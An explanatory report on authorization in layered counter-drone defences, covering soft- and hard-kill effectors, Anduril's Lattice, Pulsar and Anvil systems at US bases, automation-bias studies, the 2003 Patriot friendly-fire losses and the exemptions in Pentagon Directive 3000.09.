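# Soft-Kill and Hard-Kill Authorization in Layered Counter-Drone Systems

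## Soft kill, hard kill and the human approval step

A counter-drone system detects unauthorized drones and stops them. Armies use them over bases and front lines, and police forces over public events. The devices that stop drones, called effectors, fall roughly into two families. Soft kill acts on a drone's radio links, navigation or software without striking it. Hard kill physically damages the drone with a bullet, a missile, another aircraft or a laser. A layered defence combines several sensors and effectors, so a drone that gets past one still has to get past the next.

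In many defences, the jammer may start with little or no human input, but the gun cannot fire until a person approves the shot. Requiring this approval step only for the gun makes sense if electronic defeat is mild enough to leave to a machine. Waiting for a person takes seconds that a fast drone may not allow, but a machine that acts alone can act against the wrong target.

### One drone, start to finish

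Suppose a small quadcopter carrying an explosive charge flies towards a military base. Small drones usually fly at 20 to 45 miles per hour, according to the July 2026 handbook from Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the US military's counter-drone body, as described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026). At 45 miles per hour, the quadcopter covers two kilometres in about 100 seconds. The task force gives a top speed of 140 miles per hour for the class that includes Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone, which would cover the same distance in 32 seconds at that speed. The defenders have to approve and carry out any response before the drone covers that distance.

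The US Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023) summarizes the job in four steps: detect, identify, decide and engage. In practice, each step involves further work.

Detection comes first, and no single sensor does it well. A small drone returns a radar echo much like a bird's and flies at similar speeds. Watling and Bronk (2024) report in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a study for the British think tank RUSI, that when a crew sets a conventional air-defence radar to show slow objects, the display fills with false contacts. Radio receivers can pick up the drone's signals and sometimes locate its pilot, but they find nothing if the drone neither sends nor receives. Microphones detect rotor noise, usually within a few hundred metres, and cameras give a clear picture in good weather.

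Tracking turns a contact into a position that updates as the drone moves. A gun or laser needs an accurate track to hit anything, but an omnidirectional jammer needs almost no tracking, which is one practical reason it is easier to automate. A single microphone gives only a direction, so operators use that direction to point a camera and a laser rangefinder toward the drone.

Next, the defenders have to work out what they are looking at. In *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems*, a 2021 paper on the findings of a NATO research group he chaired, Dominicus uses "classification" for the general type (quadcopter or fixed-wing) and "identification" for the exact model. He treats intent as a separate problem. Watling and Bronk also ask how the drone knows where it is. From the answer, defenders get a clue to its mission and learn what will disrupt it.

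Mistakes are also common in identifying whose drone it is. At a large US exercise in March 2024, Watling and Bronk saw a counter-drone system classify every personal radio worn by friendly troops as a drone and promptly knock out the whole squadron's communications. The system used a soft-kill effector, but the error occurred earlier, in classification, and would have been the same with a gun.

Choosing an effector means choosing what happens to the drone, and destroying it is only one option. A quadcopter rushing at the base with a bomb requires an immediate response. One that hovers and films might be worth following because it could lead to its pilot, who could launch another if this cheap drone were lost. Dominicus lists what a decision-maker would want to know, including the likely target, the number of other drones nearby and the risk of the intervention itself, which is a lot to assess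 in 100 seconds. The approval step normally comes after the effector is chosen and before it is used.

The last step is defeat assessment, which means judging whether the countermeasure has stopped the drone. Dominicus classes it as part of forensics, the reconstruction of an incident afterwards. In a layered defence it also has to happen during the engagement, because the gun is needed only if jamming fails. A drone that has broken up in the air is easy to assess, but a jammed drone may land, hover, turn for home or keep coming. The longer the crew watches to find out, the less time it has to use the gun.

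### How the effectors work

**Control-link jamming.** The pilot of an ordinary drone sends commands over one radio link and receives video and flight data over others. A jammer transmits on the same frequencies, strongly enough to drown out the signal at the receiver. Depending on its settings, the drone may then land or fly back to a stored location. A jammer that covers a wide band will also disrupt many other devices, and its transmissions reveal its position to an enemy. To resist jamming, Russia's Lancet-3M, a drone that circles before diving on its target, receives each message on two separate frequencies that keep changing, compares the two copies and adds a third frequency if they differ. Cyber takeover, a more delicate soft-kill method, sends commands that the drone accepts as its pilot's.

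**Satellite-navigation jamming and spoofing.** Many drones use GPS or a similar service to hold position and navigate. Jamming drowns out these faint signals. The drone may then hover, land or continue on inertial sensors, which estimate position from its motion and become less accurate over time. Spoofing replaces the real signals with counterfeit ones, so the receiver computes a false position. A skilled defender can use spoofing to steer a drone away or crash it. If the computed altitude is too high, the autopilot descends to correct the error and flies into the ground. Both techniques affect every receiver nearby. Some Russian drones carry an eight-element antenna that compares the alignment of incoming signals, and Watling and Bronk found that defeating it takes specialised equipment and operators.

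Soldiers shoot at drones with whatever guns they have and mostly miss, because the range of a small object moving in three dimensions is hard to judge by eye. A laser rangefinder or radar can measure the drone's distance and speed, and a computer then calculates where to aim. Larger cannon can fire shells that burst near the target and throw out fragments. The main weakness of guns is their short range. Watling and Bronk cite an industry estimate of 1,500 metres for one common 30 mm round, a distance that a drone flying at 140 miles per hour covers in about 24 seconds. Rounds and fragments that miss fall to the ground, where they can do damage.

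**Interceptor drones** fly to the target and ram it, explode beside it or catch it in a net. A camera, laser or radar on the ground can guide them, which keeps the interceptors cheap. Ukrainian units were getting significant results with propeller-driven versions by 2024. Unlike a gun, an interceptor also carries its own sensors close to the target, so a person can get a better look before deciding, but the flight takes time.

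**Lasers.** A high-energy laser holds its beam on one spot until the drone's structure or electronics fail. At lower power, it only dazzles the camera. It handles one drone at a time and may need to dwell on each. Rain, fog and dust weaken the beam, and NDU Press (2024), the US National Defense University's publisher, also lists long acquisition times as a drawback. The beam continues past the drone, so the crew has to know what lies behind it. High-power microwave weapons, the other kind of directed energy, disrupt or burn out electronics with a strong radio pulse and can affect several drones at once.

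### Drones that jamming does not stop

Control-link jamming works only against drones that rely on a radio control link, and three types can fly without one. A fibre-optic drone exchanges commands and video with its pilot through a thin glass cable that it trails behind it. Norsk Luftvern's *Soft Kill* (2026) describes this as the dominant type of first-person-view drone (one the pilot flies through its camera) on the Ukrainian front. A pre-programmed drone follows a stored route and needs no pilot in flight. A self-guiding drone navigates by comparing its camera images with the terrain or by measuring how the ground moves beneath it.

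Norsk Luftvern slightly overstates the case in calling jamming irrelevant against pre-programmed drones as well. A drone on a stored route still has to know where it is. Many simpler models depend on satellite signals for that, and Watling and Bronk report that local jamming or spoofing of those signals can often defeat them. Jamming is least useful against drones that need neither a radio link nor satellite signals.

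Tureček and Korecki (2026) conclude in *Protection against UAVs in the Environment of Hybrid Warfare* that as these types spread, more of the work passes to guns, interceptors and lasers, though they note that soft kill still dominates in internal security. Watling and Bronk would still keep jammers everywhere, because they force an enemy to build more expensive drones and so reduce the number that the guns must deal with. But the drones that get through the jamming are then the more capable ones, and a person must approve the use of hard kill against them.

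### Two labels without an agreed meaning

"Soft kill" and "hard kill" are working labels rather than standard terms. Tureček and Korecki compared documents from the United Nations, the European Union and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and found that they use different words for the same measures and also apply the same words to different measures. The UN guidelines divide active measures into soft kill and hard kill. The EUROCAE document uses neither term. One EU handbook uses the term "kinetic" interception, which it defines to include nets and directed energy.

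Sources also classify individual effectors differently. Tureček and Korecki put lasers and microwaves under hard kill and cyber takeover under soft kill. Wang, Liu and Song (2020), in *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)*, list the interception and control of a drone's command link under "destruction", although the drone may well survive it. The American task force's handbook lists jamming both as a way to "disrupt" a drone and as a way to "defeat" one. These differences matter because people write rules with these terms. A rule that soft kill may run automatically permits different weapons depending on which list the reader uses.

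### Who decides

People and machines can share the decision in three ways. In a human-in-the-loop system, the machine does nothing to the drone until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. A fully autonomous system selects and engages targets with nobody positioned to intervene.

The difference shows when drones arrive together. If an operator needs ten seconds for each approval, twelve quadcopters take two minutes, but the one in the example above allowed only 100 seconds. Supervision removes the queue, but the supervisor must instead notice a mistake and stop it before it takes effect. With a jammer that takes effect almost at once, there may be very little time to do that.

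Dominicus wants the next generation of systems to move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control, partly because some early systems overwhelm their operators. He adds that full autonomy might be worth considering when the effector is low-risk or when the threat level is high. The first condition points towards some kinds of soft kill, but the second could justify an automatic gun in the situations where it would fire most. The American task force is more guarded and presents artificial intelligence as a tool for sorting sensor data that "does not counter drones. People do." Even so, it expects autonomy to be given more latitude in combat than in homeland defence.

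### Why soft kill gets more lenient treatment

The usual case for leniency has four parts, and each is an assumption about what happens outside the control room.

The radio spectrum recovers when a jammer is switched off, so soft kill is reversible in a way that destroying a drone is not. But the effects of losing the signal may last longer than the jamming. During an operation in March 2024, electronic protection against drones disabled the system that tracks friendly forces across a whole division's front, and Watling and Bronk report that the troops had to navigate by map for a prolonged period.

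Soft kill is also considered cheap because it uses electricity instead of missiles, but so does a laser, which most lists count as hard kill. Low cost is a good reason to use an effector early and often, but it is a poor guide to whether a person should have to approve its use.

Sentrycs' *Soft Kill*, a page from a company that sells counter-drone equipment, recommends soft-kill methods for cities, busy airfields and critical infrastructure, where debris from a hard kill could hurt someone. Jamming puts no shells into the air, but the drone still has to come down. If it loses control or flies into the ground on false altitude data, anything it was carrying comes down with it.

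The last assumption, that soft kill rarely kills anyone, matters most. Dominicus accepts that decisions may sometimes be fully automatic, since the target is inanimate and the effector may be harmless to people and animals. But he requires rules of engagement wherever an effector either endangers living creatures or could disrupt friendly operations or civilian life. A jammer can meet the second condition without hurting anybody. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (2021), a NATO body, warns that jamming may affect public and commercial communications and that peacetime law may forbid it for that reason. By Dominicus's test, a wide-area jammer beside a town needs human judgement more than a net fired over an empty field, even though the EU handbook would call the net kinetic.

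## Anduril's Lattice at US bases: approving what the system recommends

In March 2025 the US Marine Corps signed a ten-year contract worth up to $642.2 million with Anduril, an American defence company founded in 2017, to protect its bases from small drones. Ten companies had bid. The solicitation asked for non-kinetic means, such as electromagnetic disruption of a drone's flight path (Defense One, 2025). Anduril's system combines radar, cameras and radio receivers with a jammer called Pulsar and, more recently, a small interceptor drone called Anvil. An operator runs the system through Lattice, Anduril's command-and-control software, which merges readings from different sensors into tracks on a screen.

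Other US forces are adopting Lattice. US Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending US territory, owns a transportable kit built from the same parts, and Joint Interagency Task Force 401 has chosen Lattice as a main part of its counter-drone software under an $87 million contract. Vincent (2026), in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, reports that at least 20 vendors took part in the September 2026 exercise and had to feed their tracks and targeting data into Lattice. If this continues, many American operators will approve their shots on a Lattice screen, whichever company made the weapon.

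### From the first alert to the strike

*We saw a demo of the new AI system powering Anduril's vision* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) describes Anduril's demonstration of the sequence at a California test site in November 2024. A truck drove towards an imaginary base, and a camera tower recognised it as a possible threat and marked it with a dot on the screen. Lattice displayed a prompt offering to send a surveillance drone, the operator clicked, and the drone flew itself to the truck. When hills hid the truck from the tower, the drone kept the truck's position on the screen.

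Someone then got out of the truck and launched a drone, which Lattice labelled as a threat. A second prompt offered an attack drone, which flew out and locked on to the target. One more click would have sent the attack drone into the target, but Anduril is not allowed to bring down drones at that site, so the demonstration stopped there.

The whole engagement would have taken three clicks. The operator did not find the truck, label the drone or choose the response. He could presumably have refused any prompt, but the reporter describes no refusal.

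In the Marine Corps version, a person has to order the intercept. Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026) describes Anvil as "designed to autonomously track and, with human operator command, intercept" drones in the two smallest US military classes, which go up to 55 pounds. The operator acts "once a track has been designated as hostile", but the Marine Corps does not say who designates it. In Anduril's demonstration, the software applied the label. Formally, the judgement belongs to the base's commander, who may weigh the "totality of circumstances" under task force guidance that MeriTalk reports. But the commander is unlikely to be at the console, so the operator probably starts from the label on the screen.

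An Anduril spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that Lattice Mesh makes no recommendations for battlefield decisions. That may be accurate for Mesh, which is the part of the software that shares data between systems. But the prompts in the demonstration were recommendations in the ordinary sense, because the software named a threat and proposed a particular drone to deal with it. Warrior Maven also reports that the version of Lattice for US special operations forces prompts users with ways to engage and destroy a threat.

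The operator's best chance to catch a wrong label comes after launch. Anvil flies towards the target by itself, sends back pictures so a person can identify it, and strikes "once authorized", according to Anduril's text on a reseller's catalogue page, Noble's *Anvil Autonomous C-UAS Kinetic Defeat*. The strike therefore needs separate permission from the launch, and an operator who sees a bird or a hobbyist's quadcopter can withhold it. Neither Anduril nor the Marine Corps explains in these accounts whether the operator can call Anvil off after authorizing a strike. Being able to do so matters more for Anvil-M, which carries explosives and chases faster drones.

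### Can Pulsar jam without approval?

Pulsar is a radio receiver and jammer on a tripod. Older jammers rely on a library of known signals, which engineers may take years to extend. At a 2024 briefing reported in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Reveals 'Pulsar' family of AI-Learning Electronic Warfare Systems*, Anduril's strategy chief Christian Brose said that Pulsar uses machine learning to pick out unfamiliar signals, and that Anduril can get a countermeasure onto its units within hours, days or weeks. Pulsar can also jam only in the direction of the threat, which spares radio users in other directions. Army Recognition's *U.S. Anduril Reveals Pulsar Electronic Warfare System for 360° Anti-Drone Defense* (2026) describes jamming in 90-degree sectors and gives an effective range of two kilometres against the smallest drones. The quadcopter in the earlier example would cover that distance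 in about 100 seconds.

Anduril comes closest to saying that Pulsar acts alone in its advertising for Pulsar-L, a lighter model. *Introducing Pulsar-L* (2025), a company release carried by ASDNews, lists detecting, identifying, tracking and defeating drones among the model's functions and describes it as "operating autonomously so that the user can keep their eyes on the battlefield". A soldier who is watching the battlefield is not approving each transmission, so the natural reading is that Pulsar-L jams by itself. However, the release is marketing copy about one model and does not state this outright.

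Lattice's design allows software to start a task without a person. In its developer documentation, Anduril specifies that each task carries a record of "the integration, or operator, that initiated the task". An integration is another piece of software connected to Lattice. Whether jamming can start this way may depend on how a customer sets up the system.

Older official statements point the other way. In an earlier version of the base system, according to Marine Corps Systems Command, software alerted the user, and a Marine could then jam the drone's communication link. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office told reporters that policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement", as quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*. He mentioned no exception for jammers.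 The Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons, which the next section covers, draws finer distinctions.

On this evidence, Pulsar can probably jam without a person approving each target, but it is unknown whether any US base allows this. The Marine Corps uses the phrase "human operator command" only for Anvil, the interceptor. In May 2026, when the Marines' system was at five of a planned 34 installations, its product manager reported only non-kinetic successes against intruding drones. The Marines have therefore publicly described an approval step for the interceptor, which they had tested but not reported using against a real intruder, but have not said clearly whether the effectors they were using also require approval.

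### Northern Command's kit in use

Northern Command has also used Pulsar's technology against real intruders. A team of 11 runs its fly-away kit, which connects Pulsar, Anvil, infrared sensors and a sensor trailer through Lattice. The head of the command reported in written testimony to the US Senate that a kit had "successfully detected and defeated" small drones over "a strategic U.S. installation" (Guillot, 2026, *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*). This happened in the early hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

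The general did not name the effector. Five days after his testimony, a spokesperson disclosed that there had been several incursions and said that "the FAK [fly-away kit] engaged its jamming protocol during these incidents" (DefenseScoop, *U.S. military reveals more details about drone incursions at strategic base*, 2026). The jammer was presumably Pulsar, the only one in the published lists of the kit's parts. Northern Command has not reported launching Anvil.

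It also has not said who approved the jamming. The spokesperson described the kit itself as acting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drones Incursions Over B-52 Base Spark Concern* says "personnel" used the jamming protocol, but that may only be a reporter's paraphrase. Other permissions in the chain are easier to trace. Northern Command has to agree to send the kit, a process it rehearsed at an Arizona air base (Ingle, *Desert Peak tests fly-away kit authorization, deployment processes*). The base commander then has the legal authority to disrupt or defeat drones under a defence plan drawn up beforehand (Ingle, 2025, *USNORTHCOM counter-small UAS fly-away kit attains operational certification*). If that plan covers jamming, the commander may have given permission long before the drones appeared, and the last step could have been an operator's click or an automatic response.

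The spokesperson also said that the command had "not determined nefarious intent", so the jammed drones may have belonged to spies or to careless hobbyists. The team could jam them before it knew which, because a mistake would probably have meant only that a hobbyist lost a drone. Ramming a drone would be harder to justify on the same evidence. General Guillot told the senators that his forces now defeat about a quarter of the drones they detect, compared with almost none a year earlier (Military Times, 2026). He did not say how many of the defeated drones turned out to be harmless.

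The team earned its certification at an air base in North Dakota in October 2025, after engaging more than 100 targets in a week. Its members had first seen the system 30 days earlier, and one shift leader had spent most of his career loading aircraft. Northern Command's programme manager told this story to praise the team, and it suggests that Lattice is easy to learn. It also means that the operators had little experience to help them recognise a wrong recommendation.

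Official labels for the kit are as inconsistent as the wider vocabulary of soft and hard kill. A Defense Department photo caption that DefenseScoop reprinted calls Anvil a "non-kinetic, low-collateral defeat option", although Anvil works by flying into its target.

### Four intercepts at Yuma

In October 2025 the US Army named Anduril the winner of a competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that directs weapons onto targets. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) quotes an officer who called the competition a rigorous evaluation in a realistic environment, but the Army published no scores. The numbers come from an Anduril release about a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, carried by ASDNews as *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program* (2025). According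 to the release, Lattice connected to an unfamiliar sensor and effector within hours and then achieved "four out of four kills" with live fire. The trial was probably part of the Army's competition, though neither Anduril nor the Army says so. DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025) attributes the result to the company.

Connecting new equipment in hours is impressive if the usual wait is months. Four intercepts are very few for judging reliability. A system that hit its target only half the time would still hit all four in one test out of 16. Anduril opens the same release by warning of drones that swarm "by the hundreds", but it does not give the types or speeds of the four targets or say whether any flew at the same time.

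It also leaves out what the operator did. To learn whether approval adds anything, a tester would have to make the software recommend some wrong targets, such as a friendly drone or a light aircraft, and count how often the operator refused. If every target at Yuma was a correct one, an operator who approved everything would have scored perfectly. The Marine Corps' account of its separate Anvil test at Yuma, on 10 March 2026, also omits what the operator did. The Marine Corps reports that Anvil destroyed "various" small drones, but it doesn't give the number of attempts or mention any case in which the operator held back.

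### How often people accept a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems that the machine fails to flag and to follow its advice when the advice is wrong.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students did a simulated flying task that required them to watch gauges and respond to events. The gauges were always right, and half the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

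Students at a simulator differ greatly from trained operators, and a drone operator has no gauge that is always right. Expertise seems to reduce the problem without removing it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. Reading such images was part of their profession, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the drop.

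A little knowledge of AI may increase over-reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after seeing advice from a person or an AI. The respondents who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a bit more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Someone 30 days into using Lattice could plausibly fall in the middle group, although the study did not test military operators.

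The form of the advice matters too. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match friendly weapons to enemy targets. Some of the software aids only organised the information, and others recommended an action. When the software was right 80% of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy more if it recommended an action than if it only organised the information. Lattice does both. The fused track and the camera picture are information, while the threat label is a suggested conclusion and the offer of an attack drone is a suggested action.

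### The Patriot losses of 2003

These experiments put nobody in danger, but something similar had already happened in war. During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at both aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. Patriot's software classified it from its flight path as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification query but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the accident, and fired because they believed they were under attack. The inquiry criticised training that taught crews to recognise generic threats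 but neglected how to spot a false alarm. Human approval did not prevent the mistake because almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the system that had misclassified it.

On 2 April a battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had misclassified as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to a ready state without meaning to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The people involved thought that another approval step remained before launch.

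In 2005, the US Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance and found that crews ran the system largely on automatic and had learned to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack. During the campaign, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a low error rate put many friendly aircraft at risk.

A base in peacetime has the same problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 drones fly near bases in a year and ten are hostile. If the software correctly labels nine of the ten and mislabels 2% of the others as hostile, it will produce nine true alarms and about 20 false ones. An operator who approves every recommendation will act against the wrong drone about two-thirds of the time, even though the software labels about 98% of all the drones correctly. Because most of these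 recommendations are wrong, the operator's own look at the target is very useful.

### What the operator does with the time saved

Anduril's supporters can reply that good recommendations give people more time for that look. Before the automated base system, a Marine had to watch the sensors around the clock, according to the Marine Corps. MIT Technology Review describes a soldier turning a camera by hand to search for a drone, then passing its position to another soldier, sometimes through a basic messaging app. That work leaves little attention for judging whether the dot is a hobbyist's drone. In the experiment by Rovira and colleagues, reliable automation also cut decision times significantly compared with working by hand. Anvil's camera also shows the operator the target, while Patriot's software gave the crew a classification but no picture of the aircraft.

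This is a good argument for Anvil but a weaker one for Pulsar, which can jam a drone that nobody has seen up close. The operator may then have only the tower's camera and the software's reading of a radio signal. The argument also assumes that the operator uses the saved seconds for identification. Anduril promotes the Army version of Lattice as "enabling a single operator to manage multiple threats simultaneously", which means using that time to handle more drones. An operator who handles four drones in the time that one used to take has no more time to look at each than before. A later section describes how operators cope when dozens arrive.

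The order in which the screen presents information might affect how often operators accept a wrong recommendation. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) found that participants followed wrong AI advice less often when the design pushed them to think first, for instance by making them decide before they saw the advice. In Lattice, the operator could record what Anvil's camera shows before the threat label appears. This would add a few seconds to every target, and operators might well resent it, since participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their over-reliance.

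## The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons: which drone defences may run automatically

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. The department issued it in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The policy covers jammers as well as guns, because it applies to "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force".

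The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Many people believe it does, and the paper calls Colonel Pelini "simply wrong" for making that claim about drone defence in 2021. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that by the summer of 2026 the directive was at the centre of a debate in Washington about whether the government has adequate guardrails for military AI.

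### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates.

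A person can exercise judgement without approving each shot. A commander could decide that for the next hour a gun may fire at small, fast objects coming in from the sea, then switch it on and let it fire without further approval. Under the directive, the gun would have to keep to that period and area, and if it could not, it would have to stop or get more input from the operator. The operator would need training, a display that shows what the system is doing and a clear way to turn it off.

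Autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve it again before units use it operationally. They check the testing, the legal review and the design's risks to anything that is not a target. They approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it, and play no part when a drone approaches a base. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required notification of these waivers, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records.

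Shortly before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review process (FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). Either nobody had tried in about ten years to field a weapon that needed the review, or the exemptions had covered every weapon that might otherwise have needed it.

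### Four drone defences, none needing senior review

The exemptions are broad enough that four quite different ways of stopping a drone can all avoid senior review.

| Effector | Treatment in the directive | Senior review? | Human-judgment requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber takeover tool | Outside the directive, as a cyberspace capability (1.1.b) | No | No |
| Automatic jammer | Exempt as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel (1.2.d.(4)) | Probably not | Yes |
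| Interceptor that waits for approval | Exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon (1.2.d.(1)) | No | Yes |
| Gun in supervised automatic mode | Exempt for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks (1.2.d.(2)) | No, within those limits | Yes |

Directive 3000.09 restricts takeover tools the least. American military doctrine defines a cyberspace capability broadly, as a device or program designed to have an effect in or through cyberspace, and it counts the processors embedded in machines as part of cyberspace. A transmitter that feeds false commands to a drone's flight computer fits that definition well, though one could argue that it belongs with the jammers because it works by radio. The classification matters because an exempt jammer must still meet the directive's requirements on testing and human judgement, whereas a cyberspace capability need not. If a takeover tool landed a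 drone on a busy road, the directive would not have required anyone to be in a position to prevent it. Other rules govern cyber operations, and a later section covers the legal authority to use these tools inside the United States.

A jammer's exemption depends on the kind of force it uses and on its target. "Materiel" means equipment as opposed to people, so a drone qualifies. Side effects don't affect the exemption, so a jammer that silenced a whole town's phones could qualify as easily as one with a narrow beam. The directive addresses side effects separately by requiring the armed services to minimise "unintended engagements", which include force against objects that commanders did not intend to target. The system that classified friendly soldiers' radios as drones in March 2024 and jammed them seems to be a clear example.

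The testing requirement could be hard to meet for jammers that rely on frequent updates. The Department of Defense requires appropriate testing of changes made after a system's initial operational tests, to make sure they have not weakened safety features. Anduril promotes Pulsar partly on its ability to send out a countermeasure against an unfamiliar signal within hours. That speed is useful when an enemy changes frequencies, but it leaves little time to find out what else the new countermeasure disrupts.

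The interceptor qualifies as semi-autonomous because it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and identify a drone, alert the operator, choose when to fire and guide the interceptor to the target. Lattice can therefore label a drone as a threat and propose an attack without changing the weapon's category, as long as the operator makes the decision. The category depends on who decides, not how well, so an operator who accepts every recommendation still formally counts as selecting the targets.

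This exemption applies only if the weapon has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. If Anduril gave Anvil such a mode, Anvil would need senior review or a different exemption, even if most units left the mode off. But a weapon's intended use can be narrower than its abilities. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius attack drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Altius is semi-autonomous mostly because of a decision about how to use it, and people can change that decision faster than they can redesign a drone.

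### The exemption for automatic guns

The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without further orders. The directive has an exemption for weapons like this if they meet several conditions. A person must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, the targets must be materiel, and the purpose must be "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon must also protect an installation or platform with people in it, though it can be located elsewhere and connected over a network. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The exemptions are not limited to guns, so an interceptor drone with an automatic mode could also qualify.

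The directive therefore exempts automatic hard kill from senior review in the situation where human approval is hardest to manage. Twelve drones flying at 140 miles per hour towards a gun with a range of 1,500 metres would cover that distance in about 24 seconds. An operator who starts when the drones come into range and needs ten seconds for each approval could approve two shots. In automatic mode, the gun could keep firing as long as it had targets and ammunition.

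There are good reasons for the exemption. People on the base may die if the gun fires too late, the targets are machines, and it is easier to keep friendly aircraft away from a defended fixed site than from an attack deep in enemy territory. Requiring the department's most senior officials to review every defensive gun might also leave some bases without one.

A person or a machine must first recognise that an attack is under way. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 believed they faced a time-critical attack because the software had misclassified the aircraft. An automatic gun would be vulnerable to the same kind of error, and its supervisor would have perhaps 24 seconds to find the one friendly aircraft among a dozen tracks.

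That casts some doubt on whether such a gun would meet the definition of "operator-supervised", which calls for a design that lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. A stop button might satisfy this in a design review, but only a realistic test could show whether a person could press it in time during a mass attack.

Commanders need senior officials' approval to use an autonomous weapon outside the exempt purposes. A quadcopter that hovers two kilometres away and films for half an hour is neither a time-critical nor a saturation attack, so shooting it down with an automatic gun would be hard to justify under the exemption. However, the Department of Defense does not specify how many drones make a saturation attack or how few seconds make an attack time-critical. A commander who expected a raid could reasonably leave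 the gun in automatic mode for hours, which would put every harmless drone that passed at risk of being shot down.

Exempting a gun from senior review does not give its operators permission to fire it. The gun still needs testing, a legal review and approval through the ordinary purchasing process, and its operators still have to follow the law of war. The department's purchasing rules are supposed to require a written record of why the exemption applies.

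### Does the jamming exemption cover jammers?

The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force seems to fit an automatic jammer, but a cross-reference complicates this. The force must be used "in accordance with" Directive 3000.03E, the department's policy on non-lethal weapons. That policy defines a non-lethal weapon as one designed and mainly used to incapacitate people or equipment immediately, while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. The effects are supposed to be reversible. But the policy reportedly excludes electronic warfare, which includes jamming, and the Department of War's *DoW Directives*, the official list under the department's new name, shows a separate directive for electronic warfare.

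A strict reader could conclude that nobody can use a jammer in accordance with a policy that does not cover jammers. An autonomous jammer would then need senior review unless another exemption applied. Under this reading, the jamming exemption would cover little, though it could still apply to devices such as a radio-frequency transmitter that stalls a car's engine.

A looser reading is that users must follow 3000.03E only where it applies. The Department of Defense's flow chart for deciding which weapons need review supports this reading, because it uses the same test of non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel but leaves out 3000.03E. However, other paragraphs refer to 3000.03E "where applicable" and this one does not, which supports the stricter reading.

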